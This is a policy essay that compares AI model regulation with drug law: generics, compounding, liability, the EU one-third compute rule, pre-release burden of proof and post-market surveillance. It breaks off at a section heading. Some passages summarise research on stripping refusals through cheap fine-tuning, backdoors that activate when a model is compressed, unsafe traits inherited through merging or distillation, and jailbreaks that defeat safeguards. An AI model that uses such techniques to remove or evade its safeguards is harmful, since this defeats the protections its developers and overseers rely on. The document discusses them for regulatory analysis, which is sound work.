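People who download a model's weights keep copies that the developer can't recall, and they also alter the weights and share the results. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards. Many other derivative models are harmless, such as versions that write better Finnish or fit on a phone. A regulator couldn't review all of them from scratch, so it would have to decide which ones can rely on the original's approval. Drug regulators face a similar question with generic drugs, which copy an approved drug, and with compounded drugs, which a pharmacy mixes or alters itself.

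### How a generic relies on the original's trials

Since 1984, American law has let companies sell copies of older drugs without repeating the large trials. According to USP, which sets American quality standards for medicines, a copy must have the same active ingredient, strength, dosage form, route into the body and labelling as the original. The company must also show bioequivalence, meaning that the body absorbs the copy at a rate and to an extent that do not differ significantly from the original, at the same dose and under similar conditions.

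FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) describes the usual study. Healthy volunteers take the copy and the original on separate occasions, in random order, with enough time in between for the first dose to leave the body. Researchers take 12 to 18 blood samples after each dose, from which they work out the drug's highest concentration and the total exposure over time. For each measure they calculate the ratio of the copy's average to the original's, with a 90% confidence interval. The whole interval must lie between 80% and 125%. (The limits are symmetrical as ratios, since 80% is 1 divided by 1.25.)

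A generic's whole interval must fall between 80% and 125% of the original's exposure, not just its average. This is stricter than letting a generic deliver 20% less of the drug or 25% more, which is how people often understand the rule. A copy whose total exposure averages 95% of the original's, with an interval from 88% to 103%, would pass. One that averages 112%, with an interval from 98% to 128%, would fail because its interval extends above 125%. Across about 2,000 studies of generics that the FDA approved over 12 years, total exposure differed from the original's by less than 4% on average. Companies must also submit their failed studies of the same formulation, so they can't repeat a study until one passes and report only that one.

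Such a small study is enough because nearly all the effects of these drugs, good or bad, depend on how much of the drug reaches the blood. If the same molecule reaches the blood at the same concentration, doctors can use the original's trials to predict the copy's effects.

### Pharmacies that make their own versions

Some patients need a drug in a form that no company sells. A child may be unable to swallow tablets, or an adult may be allergic to a dye. Section 503A of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets a licensed pharmacist prepare a version for a particular patient with a prescription. The pharmacist doesn't have to get FDA approval or follow the manufacturing standards for drug factories, but may not regularly make what is essentially a copy of a drug already on sale.

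The New England Compounding Center, a pharmacy in Massachusetts, used this exemption to operate more like a drug manufacturer, shipping drugs in bulk around the country, sometimes using prescriptions with made-up patient names. In 2012 mould contaminated three batches of a steroid that doctors inject near the spine for back pain. By the official count, 753 people in 20 states fell ill, many of them with meningitis, and 64 died. The FDA had sent the pharmacy a warning letter in 2006, but the agency was unsure how far its authority over pharmacies went, partly because courts disagreed about whether section 503A was still valid.

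In 2013 Congress created a category between the pharmacy and the drug factory, called the "outsourcing facility." Under section 503B, these facilities can supply hospitals without a prescription for each patient if they register with the FDA, meet factory standards, accept inspections and report serious adverse events. They don't need approval for each product. Registration is voluntary, but a pharmacy that doesn't register has to stay within the limits of section 503A.

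Semaglutide, the ingredient in the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, shows how sellers can stretch these exemptions. Compounders may copy a drug while the FDA lists it as in shortage, and from 2022 they sold semaglutide to very large numbers of patients. The FDA declared the shortage over in February 2025 and told compounders to stop making copies by late spring. Some sellers then changed the dose or added vitamin B12 and argued that the result was no longer a copy. The FDA had meanwhile received reports of overdoses, some in patients who had measured the wrong amount from a vial.

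A modified open-weight model is usually more like a compounded drug than a generic one. In both cases, someone has changed the product on purpose, often for a good reason, but has little evidence of their own that the new version is safe.

### Injured patients with nobody to sue

The requirement that generics match the original can shield their makers from liability. Gladys Mensing developed a lasting movement disorder after taking generic metoclopramide, a stomach drug, and sued the makers for failing to warn of the danger. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected her claim because federal law required the generic's label to match the original's, so the makers couldn't have strengthened the warning on their own.

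Two years later, in *Mutual v. Bartlett*, the court overturned a $21 million award to Karen Bartlett, who had lost much of her skin and most of her sight after taking a generic painkiller. Her lawyers had argued that the drug's design was unreasonably dangerous. The court ruled that the maker couldn't legally change the ingredients either.

The maker of a brand-name drug can strengthen its warnings without waiting for the FDA, so patients who took the brand can often sue over inadequate warnings. Patients who took the generic usually can't sue the brand's maker, because it didn't sell them the drug they took, though courts in a few states, including California, allow it. They can still sue the generic's maker over a badly made batch or a label that didn't keep up with the brand's. About nine in ten American prescriptions are for generics, so many people have weaker legal protection than they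 probably realise. The FDA proposed in 2013 to let generic makers update their own warnings, but withdrew the proposal in 2018.

In both cases the court tied liability to the power to change the product. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model has that power, so the same reasoning wouldn't protect them. A similar gap could still open because the modifier may be anonymous or have no money, while the original developer can argue that someone else made the version that caused the harm.

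### Could a derivative model pass a bioequivalence test?

The answer depends on how someone made it:

| Derivative model | How someone makes it | Nearest thing to a bioequivalence test |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Copying the file | Matching digital fingerprints |
| Compressed version | Storing each weight less precisely | Comparing both models' outputs on the same prompts |
| Fine-tune | Training the weights further | Comparing particular abilities and refusals |
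| Merge | Combining the weights of several models | None that covers the whole model |
| Model trained on another's outputs | Teaching a second model to imitate the first | None that covers the whole model |

Matching fingerprints of the weight files are better evidence that one model is an exact copy of another than any blood test is that a generic drug is equivalent to the original. But if the original model's approval depended on the developer's filters and monitoring, that approval shouldn't carry over to the copy.

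Compression is the most promising case for a real equivalence test. Testers could run each test prompt through the original and compressed models, just as each volunteer in a generic drug trial takes both pills, and compare the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next word. A language model generates all its text from those probabilities, so they are its closest equivalent to a drug's concentration in the blood. But the probabilities are different for every prompt, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. This might be good enough for catching accidental damage, but it works less well against sabotage. Kazuki Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed in 2024 that someone can build a model that behaves normally at full precision and harmfully once a user compresses it.

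A test based on ordinary benchmarks could wrongly classify a fine-tuned model as equivalent to the original even if it had lost most of its safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed nearly all the refusals from Meta's Llama 2 chat model using a single graphics processor and less than $200, and its general benchmark scores hardly changed. Casper and colleagues add that even well-meant fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

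Testers could compare refusals directly, but they would have to choose the measure carefully. Suppose the original model refuses 98% of dangerous requests and the fine-tuned version refuses 96%. The ratio of the two refusal rates is 98%, well within limits like those used for generic drugs. But the share of dangerous requests that the model answers has doubled from 2% to 4%, and that ratio is far outside the limits. Comparing refusals would also miss any dangerous ability that the fine-tuning had added.

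Merging is harder still, because the merged model has several parent models. Hasan Hammoud and colleagues found in 2024 that a merged model can inherit poor safeguards from a single unsafe parent. Drug law requires separate approval for a tablet that combines two approved drugs, since their individual approvals don't establish that the combination is safe and useful. The company generally also has to show that each ingredient contributes to the tablet's effect.

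A model trained on another model's outputs may share none of its weights. It can gain the first model's abilities without its refusals if the developer leaves the refusals out of the training data. It can also gain traits that nobody can see in that data. In a 2025 experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues, a model trained on number sequences generated by a model with a preference for owls developed the same preference, but only when the two models had started from the same or very similar weights. It would be sensible to treat a model made this way as a new product.

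For open-weight models, a regulator can avoid much of this by judging the original with its refusals already removed. A later fine-tune that removes them would then add little danger that the regulator hasn't considered. The original's approval would cover a range of altered versions, and the regulator would need to know how much work it takes to produce a version outside that range.

### How well models resist tampering

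Fine-tuning can typically undo most safeguards in open-weight models within a few hundred steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Developers usually add these safeguards after the main training.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by removing documents about certain hazardous areas of biology from the training data. They then trained several models from scratch on the filtered data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (fragments of text), more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood.

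O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 fine-tuning steps isn't very much in absolute terms, since someone able to run a hundred can probably run thousands. Good training data may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing power. The researchers also used small models, with 6.9 billion weights, and tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions. A filtered model could still use hazardous information supplied in a document, and none of the defences they tried withstood an attack that combined such a document with fine-tuning.

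Results elsewhere are mixed. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work best for whole fields of science or engineering, and poorly for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. One attempt with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss didn't work. Nobody knows whether filtering could remove a model's ability to attack software without also removing its ability to defend it. Defences are also hard to compare because researchers use different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to address this with a common set of tests.

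A regulator can't yet certify a model as tamper-proof, and Casper and colleagues think the most anyone can hope for is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome. But a regulator could ask developers to report how much hostile fine-tuning their model withstood. These reports would be most useful for safeguards against dangerous knowledge and least useful for refusals, which almost anyone with some skill can remove.

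### Europe's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act allows that modifying a model may create a new one, but it doesn't specify when the modifier takes on a developer's duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the "provider" of the new version, the Act's term for the company responsible for it, only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

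Modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute use a fixed threshold instead. It is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original belongs to the Act's most capable class, models "with systemic risk", and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips would take roughly 33 years to reach the higher threshold.

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of training tokens. A modifier who keeps the model the same size would therefore have to train it on about a third as many tokens as the original developer did. If the developer used 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is about 5 trillion:

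| Change to the model | Training tokens | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Removing its refusals | 1 million | 0.00002% |
| Teaching it to attack software | 10 billion | 0.2% |
| Merging it with an unsafe model | None | 0% |
| Improving its use of Asian languages | 6 trillion | 120% |

Only the last modifier becomes a provider, and that change is probably the least dangerous of the four. The heaviest attack in *Deep Ignorance* would also fall far short. It used 300 million tokens on models trained on 550 billion, or about 0.16% of the threshold. (Those models were too small for the Commission to count them as general-purpose in the first place.)

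*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes the same criticism of the threshold, then argues that restricting open weights misses the real problem, because people can also strip safeguards from hosted models whose developers offer fine-tuning. That is true, but the developer of a hosted model can inspect the training data, test the result and close the customer's account, which nobody can do for weights that a stranger has downloaded.

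The European Commission has a decent reason for setting the threshold so high. Nearly all fine-tuning is harmless, and a small company that adapts a model to answer plumbing questions shouldn't have to produce a developer's paperwork. The Commission's *General FAQ* presents the rule as a way to spare most modifiers that work. Those who cross the threshold mostly have to document only what they changed, but if the original was a model with systemic risk, they must also assess and reduce that risk. The Commission concedes that few modifications may reach the threshold today and that it may change its approach.

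The existing guidelines leave some room to catch dangerous changes. Compute is only an indication, and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk, which removing a powerful model's safeguards might well cause. But the FAQ describes the one-third threshold as the specific condition for becoming a provider, so a modifier who stayed below it would have good grounds to believe they had not become one. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

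Which rules apply also depends on who changes the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, when a developer compresses or merges its own model, or trains a smaller one on its outputs, the result counts as part of the original model's lifecycle. If an outsider does the same thing, the rules for modifiers apply. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that it is uncertain whether some modified models are regulated at all, because the guidelines never clearly define an AI model.

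### Who should answer for a modified model

The original developer is the easiest party to find and usually has the most money and expertise. It also chose to publish the weights and could have predicted that people would remove the model's refusals. The objection to holding it liable is that it can't control what strangers do afterwards. If developers had to pay for every harm from every altered version, few would release open weights, and the public would lose the benefits of open models. Carpenter and Ezell describe a related problem for regulators, who may be fully informed about the original model but never see the modified one.

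Modifiers know what they changed, and holding them responsible fits the Supreme Court's reasoning about generic drugs. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a similar rule for AI systems in sensitive uses, under which someone whose changes make a system high-risk may become its new provider. But a modifier may be a student using a false name, and even an honest modifier often lacks the original training data and the money for serious tests. Companies can divide the duties by contract, and Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) recommends doing so because the Act leaves the division unclear. However, such a contract doesn't help injured third parties, and people don't negotiate one before downloading free model weights.

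Europe's new product liability directive deals with part of this. It covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer, so people injured by the product could sue them. But the directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it wouldn't cover a hobbyist who uploads a stripped model for free.

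Hosts such as Hugging Face are few and easy for a regulator to find. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's provider is the person who uploads it, not the site that hosts it. Making hosts fully liable would mean asking them to test more than two million models. They would probably respond by deleting anything that looked risky, including useful research, and the worst files would move to sites that don't cooperate.

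Users are responsible for their own crimes, and using an AI model should not change that. But punishing users is too weak as the only remedy. People download gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's open-weight models, more than 3 million times a month, so nobody can check everyone who downloads it, and a prison sentence doesn't compensate the victims of a large attack.

I would not expect any one of these to work alone, and the law doesn't have to choose only one.

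The original developer could be responsible for harm from predictable changes that take little compute, especially the removal of refusals, because it can test for them before release. A modifier who publishes a version with new dangerous abilities should be responsible for those abilities, however little compute the change took. Rules could require hosts to remove such versions once someone reports them, and to run basic safety tests on the most downloaded modified versions.

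Under rules patterned on compounding law, businesses that offer modified models to many customers could register, keep records of their changes and report serious incidents without seeking full approval. Regulators could leave alone people who alter a model for their own use, as section 503A mostly does for local pharmacists. The comparison fails when one of those people posts the modified model online, because users worldwide could have it by the next day, which isn't possible with a single bottle of medicine. The duties would therefore have to start at publication, before anyone knows how many people will use the model.

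## Who must prove what before release

A developer that only has to register a model and report incidents can release it before anyone knows how dangerous it is. When there isn't enough evidence to show that a model is either dangerous or safe enough, it goes on sale if the regulator has the burden of proof and stays off the market if the developer does. A duty to publish test results is weaker than either rule, because the developer doesn't have to persuade anyone.

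American drug law has assigned the burden of proof in three ways. Under the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, a company could sell a medicine without showing it was safe, and the government had to prove in court that it was adulterated or falsely labelled. The FDA could seize a poisonous liquid antibiotic in 1937 only because the maker had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. From 1938 a company had to file evidence of safety, but the FDA had only 60 days to refuse the drug, according to Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024). Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who refused to clear thalidomide, had to keep finding the company's application incomplete to restart the clock. Since 1962 a company has had to wait for the FDA to approve its drug, so the drug stays off the market if the agency does nothing.

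### Where today's AI rules fall

None of the main American or European rules for general-purpose models goes as far as the 1962 law:

| Rule | Developer's duty before release | If evidence of safety is missing |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | None, but it may offer officials early access | Release can go ahead |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None in law, though six companies promised internal controls and an outside auditor | Release can go ahead |
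| California and New York laws | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Release can go ahead, but the state can fine a developer that doesn't publish |
| Illinois law | Annual outside audits, not tied to a particular release | Release can go ahead |
| EU AI Act | For the most capable models, assess and reduce severe risks | Release needs no approval, but the Commission can later fine the developer or restrict the model |

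California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to explain how they handle catastrophic risks, but neither requires an official to accept the explanation before a release. Illinois's S.B. 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). An auditor could find serious faults months after the model went on sale.

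The EU's AI Act puts a burden of proof on developers in one place. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to the most capable class, which has the heaviest duties. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission rejects the argument if the developer hasn't supported it well enough. But the Commission's decision affects only which duties apply, and the developer can sell the model either way.

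### What Congress is considering

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026, as Keith (2026) noted in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The most detailed bill on frontier safety is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside verifiers to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Risk is acceptable under the bill if a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk that remains.

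The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. If the evidence was still unclear when the order expired, the model could return. As in 1906, the government would have the burden of proof, but it could act faster.

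The bill is stricter with verifiers than with developers. Officials could license a verifier only if they found its methods adequate. The verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it showed that it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate repair that the developer did not make. This should discourage lenient verification. But someone has to check the verifiers, and the bill gives the new office no hiring authority and no authorised budget, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

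Trahan is rewriting the bill and may advance it without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The July version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Under an outline she released on 19 November, stricter state laws would remain in force, but she had not published the full text ten days later (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

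Senators were also negotiating a bill in September that would let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Under such a power, the government has the burden of proof if officials may block only models they have shown to be unsafe, but the developer has it if they may block any model that nobody has shown to be safe.

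In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models. It considers the scope and timing uncertain because the president is still a Republican.

### Proof without drug trials

A developer can have the burden of proof without running anything like a Phase III trial. In 1988 explosions and fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. Britain then required operators to submit a safety case for each offshore installation and to wait for the regulator to accept it. In the safety case, the operator identifies the main hazards, explains how it controls each one, and supports this with calculations, inspections and drills rather than randomised trials.

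Salvador proposes a similar process for AI, based on how American officials certify aircraft. While the developer trains a model, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. The AI Now Institute points out that drug companies and FDA staff also agree on endpoints in advance, whereas AI companies usually choose their own methods and measures for red teaming (hiring people to attack a model). Early agreement would bind developers and also make it harder for officials to add demands at the last minute.

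According to the AI Now Institute, the FDA has the most power over a company before its drug goes on sale. An AI regulator would have the same advantage only if it could reject safety cases rather than just receive them.

However, a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An AI regulator would need staff who could find the weak point in a developer's argument and had no reason to overlook it.

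### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to release a hosted model and has to show that it can't materially help an attacker. That claim is too vague to test, so the developer and the regulator first agree on what it means. They define the attacker as someone with no security training who wants to break into a small company's network. They compare what that person can do with the model to what the same person could do with a search engine and ordinary hacking tools, but no AI. They count help as material if it raises the attacker's chance of success by more than a tenth.

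The FRONTIER Act uses a similar baseline. It disregards information that people can easily find elsewhere, unless the only other source is another AI model of this kind. This prevents developers from justifying a new model by pointing to an earlier one that gives the same information.

The developer then runs a trial in which 400 novices attack a practice network. (All the results here are invented.) Of the 200 without AI, 10% get in, so the agreed limit is 11%. Of the 200 who use the model with its safeguards off, 22% get in. The model can clearly help, so the safety case has to rest on the safeguards. Outside experts attack the safeguards for several weeks, and the developer estimates from the results that 5% of novices would get past them. If the other 95% do no better than people without AI, the average chance of success is 10% plus 0.05 × 12 percentage points, or 10.6%, which is within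 the limit.

The estimate of 5% is the weakest step. The limit allows at most one novice in 12, or 8.3%, to get past the safeguards, but a jailbreak posted online would work for nearly every attacker until the developer fixed it. If attacks were spread evenly over the year, the average would exceed the limit once public jailbreaks had worked for about 13 days in total. It would probably take fewer days, because attackers would be busiest while a jailbreak worked.

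The trial is also fairly small, so its 95% interval for the unprotected model's effect is wide, from about 5 to 19 percentage points. If the effect were 19 points, the 5% of novices who get past the safeguards would use up nearly the whole allowance, and one day with a public jailbreak would exceed the limit.

A regulator could refuse this application without claiming that the model is dangerous. It could say that the developer has no record of how quickly it repairs jailbreaks, and that the claim fails if the model's true effect is near the top of the interval. The developer could then run a larger trial, collect repair times during a limited release, or offer the model's hacking abilities only to vetted customers. To publish the weights, the developer would need an argument that didn't rely on safeguards.

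Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could probably release the model on the same evidence. To block the release, the Secretary would have to show that a catastrophe is imminent, and uncertainty about a 5% estimate doesn't show that.

### Delay and the advantage to large companies

The most common objection to approval is that it delays useful products. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an article in the newsletter Out of Control, gives the example of the heart drug propranolol. The FDA first approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure until the second half of the 1970s. The article cites experts who estimate that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. It adds that officials get blamed when an approved drug does harm, but rarely when patients die waiting for one. Delaying a general-purpose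 model could hold back many fields at once, including medicine.

Delaying a model's release has a serious cost. If a new model is worth $10 billion a year more to its users than the model it replaces, a 60-day wait would cost them about $1.6 billion.

Regulators can shorten the wait, though. Research and trials take up most of the 10 to 15 years the article quotes for developing a drug, while the FDA's review takes ten months. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees in return for meeting deadlines, and review times roughly halved over the following years. An AI regulator could save more time by agreeing on the tests during training, as Salvador suggests. It could also reserve the 1962 rule for models near a severe-harm limit and use the 1938 rule for the rest. Under the 1938 rule, the developer files its evidence and releases the model unless the regulator objects within, say,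 30 days.

Out of Control also argues that approval favours large companies, which can afford lawyers and survive delays. A $5 million trial is 0.05% of a $10 billion budget but 10% of a $50 million one. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by requiring outside verifiers only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. But a small company can build a dangerous model, perhaps cheaply by training it on a larger model's outputs. It would be better to base the requirement on the model's abilities, and to use public money for the tests that small developers can't afford.

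Large companies can also influence a voluntary system. CyberScoop reported that the June executive order gives AI companies significant influence over which models it covers.

### Free speech

A rule that makes developers get permission for a tool that produces speech might be an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning that the government blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Out of Control makes this argument without citing any cases, but some support it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that a film censor must prove that a film is not protected speech, and must get a quick decision from a court. Drug law instead puts the burden of proof on the applicant. In 1999 a federal appeals court found that export licensing for encryption code was a prior restraint, although it later withdrew the opinion.

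Courts more readily accept permit requirements that don't depend on what people say. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court let a city require permits for large events in its parks without following the film-censorship procedures, as long as officials had clear standards and courts could review their decisions. A regulator would therefore probably find it easier to defend blocking the release of a model that can break into networks by itself than one whose answers explain how to grow a virus. The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether a model's weights or its answers count as speech.

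This objection doesn't rule out approval, but it is a good reason to limit refusals to a few specified abilities and guarantee a fast appeal. It also favours the FRONTIER Act's approach of leaving the burden of proof with the government, which would be easier to defend in court than a full approval rule.

### Can anyone prove that a model is safe?

Nobody can prove that a model will never help an attacker. Drugs aren't "proven safe" either, to use Kevin Hassett's phrase, because trials only show that certain risks are below some limit. The developer in the example has to support a claim that is just as limited, covering one kind of attacker and one size of effect.

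The objection is right about dangers that nobody has listed and catastrophes too rare to measure. A law that required proof that a model posed no such risks would force the regulator to refuse every application. A legislature that wants that result should explicitly ban the models, so that voters can see what it has chosen.

### Arbitrary officials

A regulator that can refuse a model can also punish a company the government dislikes. The Cato Institute expects any licensing agency for AI to become political, especially because models produce speech. But it considers the informal system of 2026 worse in some ways, because officials can call a test voluntary and then punish a company that declines by using other powers, such as export controls or declaring the company a supply-chain risk. Before the June order came out, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties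 group, told Engadget that an opaque process could let officials use security as a pretext for blocking a model on political grounds (*Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*).

Cato objects mostly to the lack of published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal, all of which a statute can supply. It wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and puts officials under outside checks. Under the FRONTIER Act, a suspension order would have to state its basis and what the developer must do to have it lifted, and Congress would receive a copy. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through such an order, but they could still restrict one by citing a different reason, such as ordinary export policy.

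Officials can abuse formal procedures too. Frances Kelsey held up thalidomide's application at the FDA by repeatedly finding gaps in it. She had good reason, but an official with a grudge could do the same to an AI developer. A statute could make this harder by requiring the regulator to raise all known objections at once, and by letting a court order a decision if the regulator misses its deadline.

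## Watching the product after release

Drug trials can't reveal every side effect, so regulators keep collecting evidence after a drug goes on sale, a practice called post-market surveillance. General-purpose AI models need this surveillance at least as much as drugs do.

### Reports from doctors, patients and companies

The oldest method is the spontaneous report. American doctors and patients who suspect that a drug has done harm can choose whether to tell the FDA, but companies have to report it. A company generally has 15 days to report a serious reaction that isn't on the label after learning of it. Merck Manuals' *FDA Adverse Events Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard* explains that these are called expedited reports and that companies submit milder or already listed reactions separately.

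In March 2026 the FDA began replacing FAERS, its database of adverse drug event reports, and six other databases with a single Adverse Event Monitoring System. The old databases handled about 6 million reports a year on products from vaccines to animal food, according to the FDA. The new system publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. Companies' duties to submit reports did not change, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026).

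### How analysts find a signal

Nobody can spot every pattern by reading millions of reports, so analysts start with a statistical comparison. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed a simple one with British data. They compared the share of a drug's reports that mention a certain event with the share for all other drugs. Here is an invented example:

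| | Liver failure | Other events | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Liver failure makes up 4% of reports about the new drug and 1% of reports about the other drugs, so the proportional reporting ratio is 4. Analysts commonly call this a signal if there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2 and the chi-squared statistic, which rises as chance becomes a less likely explanation, is at least 4. Here it is about 45. *Quarterly persistence as a signal prioritization framework in FAERS* applied these thresholds and one other test to reports from 2025.

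A signal is only a reason to investigate. Of the 481 signals Evans and colleagues found in reports from 1996 to 1998, 70% were reactions doctors already knew about, 13% were probably due to the patients' illness, and 17% needed more study.

The ratio also depends on what else people report. If patients sent in 1,500 reports of nausea from the new drug, liver failure would make up 20 of 2,000 reports, or 1%. The signal would disappear although the drug was no safer. If lawyers instead filed 100 more reports of liver failure, the ratio would rise to 20. Lawyers submitted about half of the reports on a bladder drug studied in *Post-marketing safety of pentosan polysulfate sodium*. News coverage can have a similar effect, according to *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*.

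Publishing the reports lets outsiders look for signals. But Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024), in *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, describe a surge of papers based on public databases that has caused unjustified alarm and made real signals harder to find. A public register of AI incidents would probably attract similar papers.

### What the reports miss

Most adverse drug reactions are never reported to regulators. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review of 37 studies from 12 countries, found that a median of 94% went unreported overall, and a median of 85% in studies of specific serious reactions. Even for toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin peel away, Canada's monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 cases, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

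If 94% of cases go unreported, 100 reports represent about 1,700 cases. But the middle half of the studies' estimates ranged from 82% to 98%, so 100 reports could represent anywhere from about 560 to 5,000 cases. The FDA warns that nobody can use its reports to estimate how often a reaction occurs. It also says that many reports are duplicates and that it hasn't verified the information in them.

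Spontaneous reports work best for an unusual harm that appears soon after a patient takes the drug, like the bowel blockages after RotaShield. A doctor is unlikely to suspect an arthritis pill when a 70-year-old has a heart attack, because heart attacks are common at that age. Vioxx, an arthritis drug that raised the risk of heart attacks, stayed on sale for five years before a randomised trial led the maker to withdraw it.

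### Searching health records

To calculate a rate, the FDA needs to know how many people took the drug. In 2007 Congress told it to build a system, now called Sentinel, for searching health records. Insurers and health systems keep their own records in a common format. The FDA sends them a program to run on their own computers, and they generally send back totals instead of patients' files.

In an early search, the FDA studied dabigatran, a blood thinner it had approved in 2010. The agency had received many more reports of serious bleeding for dabigatran than for warfarin, the older alternative. But doctors tend to report harm from a new drug more readily than from a familiar one. When the FDA searched the records, it found that bleeding was no more common among new users of dabigatran than among new users of warfarin.

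A later study of more than 134,000 Medicare patients partly corrected that answer. Patients on dabigatran had more bleeding in the stomach and gut than those on warfarin, but fewer strokes and deaths. Health records can also mislead, but researchers can use them to estimate how often harms occur.

### Studies that companies promise to do

The FDA can also require a company to keep studying its drug, or accept a written promise to do so. Moore and Furberg (2014), in *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks*, tracked the 20 drugs that the agency approved in 2008. Eight had gone through expedited review, after efficacy trials in which a median of only 104 patients took the drug, so the later studies were important. By 2013, companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 study commitments (31%) and submitted results for only eight more. Five of the 20 drugs had received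 a new or expanded boxed warning, the most prominent kind of drug warning.

Companies are still slow to meet FDA's requirements. According to the agency's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, by September 2024 companies had fulfilled 35% of the requirements it set in the 2018 fiscal year. Another 24% were behind schedule, and the agency had released companies from 20%, for instance because a study was no longer feasible. Some delays have good explanations, such as trouble finding volunteers. But FDA had not received 13% of the progress reports due in the 2024 fiscal year by the end of that year.

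Companies seem more likely to finish required studies on time when they have more to lose. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* looked at 52 uses of promising drugs that had received accelerated approval, which the FDA can withdraw if later trials have poor results. By January 2024, companies had fulfilled half of the required efficacy studies, and only five were late. Companies have less reason to hurry with the studies in children that the FDA often requires for drugs it has approved for adults, because they are already selling those drugs to adults. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* found that companies completed only 24.3% of these studies by the original deadline.

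If an AI developer took six years to finish a study of a model, hardly anyone would still be using that model. A regulator could refuse to consider a developer's next model until the developer had submitted the studies it promised for the last one.

### What the operator of a hosted model can see

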